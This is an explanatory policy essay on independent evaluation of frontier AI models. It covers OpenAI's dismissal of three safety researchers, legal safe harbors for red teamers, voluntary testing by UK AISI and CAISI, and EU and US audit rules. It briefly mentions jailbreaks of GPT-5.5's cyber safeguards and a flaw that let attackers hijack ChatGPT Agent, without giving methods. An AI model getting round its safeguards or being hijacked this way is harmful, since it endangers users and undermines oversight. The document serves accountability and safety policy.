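Evaluators depend on a company's staff to tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, though he wrote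 that talking to METR was his job.

Korbak said nobody told him what he had said wrong or put the reason in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the remaining staff will conclude they could be fired next if they raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

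OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations about working with outsiders. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. That implies the misconduct included such sharing, so the two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason they were fired.

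Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers say they never saw it. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, but other employees need to know what they may tell an evaluator. If the company won't explain what the three researchers did wrong, their former colleagues are safest saying very little.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It doesn't protect them if they report the same danger to METR.

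### Testing without an agreement

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer don't need its approval to publish, but their research may break its rules. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which red teamers try to do. The company could close the researcher's account or sue.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbor), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbor). The paper suggested that companies could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, so that companies couldn't favour friendly researchers.

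Companies would lose little by promising not to sue researchers, since they seldom gain much from suing academics. Promising not to ban researchers' accounts is riskier, because bans are an important defence against misuse and a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Vetting by an outside body would deal with much of this risk, but it would slow the research and might exclude people without a university post, who have found many flaws in ordinary software.

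Many participants at an October 2024 workshop, whose speakers included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, agreed that outside evaluators needed more legal and technical protection. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

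Companies have adopted the proposal piecemeal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a template that companies can use to promise not to take legal action against good-faith AI research. Each company still decides whether to make such a promise and can later withdraw it.

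Outside researchers look for harms that the embedded evaluators mostly don't. The Oversight Board studied political speech and the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied advice on self-harm, both by testing publicly available models. None of OpenAI's four agreements covers needless refusals, discrimination or bad advice to teenagers, so the public will still rely on outsiders for evidence about these harms.

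### What government testers can insist on

Government institutes in Britain and the United States depend on companies agreeing to let them test models. OpenAI describes its arrangements with CAISI and UK AISI as voluntary. The developer decides which version of a model to hand over and when, and it can release the model before the institute has finished testing.

UK AISI couldn't verify the repair of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but OpenAI said its own outside red teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that this left the public with only the company's word. A voluntary tester can report that it didn't get what it needed, as UK AISI did, but it can't delay the release until it finishes testing.

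Voluntary testing has worked well when both sides wanted the same thing, as when CAISI found that attackers could hijack ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI quickly fixed the flaw. Compulsory testing might make developers more guarded and involve more lawyers. But voluntary testing offers little protection against developers that are in a hurry or don't want to know what testers would find, and these developers are also the most likely to release something dangerous.

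### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest rules in force. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The accompanying code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, also calls for independent outside evaluators. The code allows exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

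Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluator and probably pays. The European AI Office receives the developer's full report on the model, and the public gets a summary at most. But since August 2026, the Act has also let the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access that can include source code. Experts appointed by the Commission wouldn't depend on the developer for future work.

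No federal law in the United States gives outside evaluators a comparable right, but states have begun to write their own rules. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. A legal duty takes away a developer's strongest threat against a strict auditor, which is to have no audit at all. The developer can still hire a more lenient auditor, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that the rules on how auditors are chosen and paid will matter as much as the duty itself. OpenAI alone released several major models in 2026, and at that pace it will release many more before the first compulsory audit.

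California's SB 813 and AB 1405 focus on those who check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Developers could have chosen which approved body to use, so if the bodies had depended on fees, they would have had a reason to compete by being lenient. The bodies would have reported each year to the attorney general and the legislature.

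The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and would have let people report auditors' misconduct to that agency. The audited company would have received the audit report. Such a register could expose dishonest auditors, but it would not give auditors any new right to see a company's training records.

The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is a voluntary pledge. OpenAI's four November agreements show how it works. The company chose the evaluators, negotiated what they could see and will review their reports before publication. If OpenAI ended the agreements early, no court could use the Accord to make it continue.

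The FRONTIER Act is a federal bill and gives evaluators no rights unless Congress passes it. Advocates disagree about what a federal law should do first. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes safety claims for relying entirely on tests by companies or vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes also test models. The paper proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and arrange their funding, so that developers would no longer decide who is qualified.

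Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks the government has to provide independent checks at first, because there is no private market for them yet. It would let private firms take over gradually, but only with government approval, and officials would keep the power to act when those firms fail. ARI also argues that a weak federal law shouldn't override state laws on the most capable models. Otherwise, Congress could pass a law that gave evaluators very little and cancel the audits that Illinois has already required.

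In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and 79 other incidents, by the state attorney general's count. The state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and to have employees questioned under oath, so it may obtain records that OpenAI's embedded evaluators can't see. But it would get them only after the harm has happened, and a judge may keep some of them from the public.
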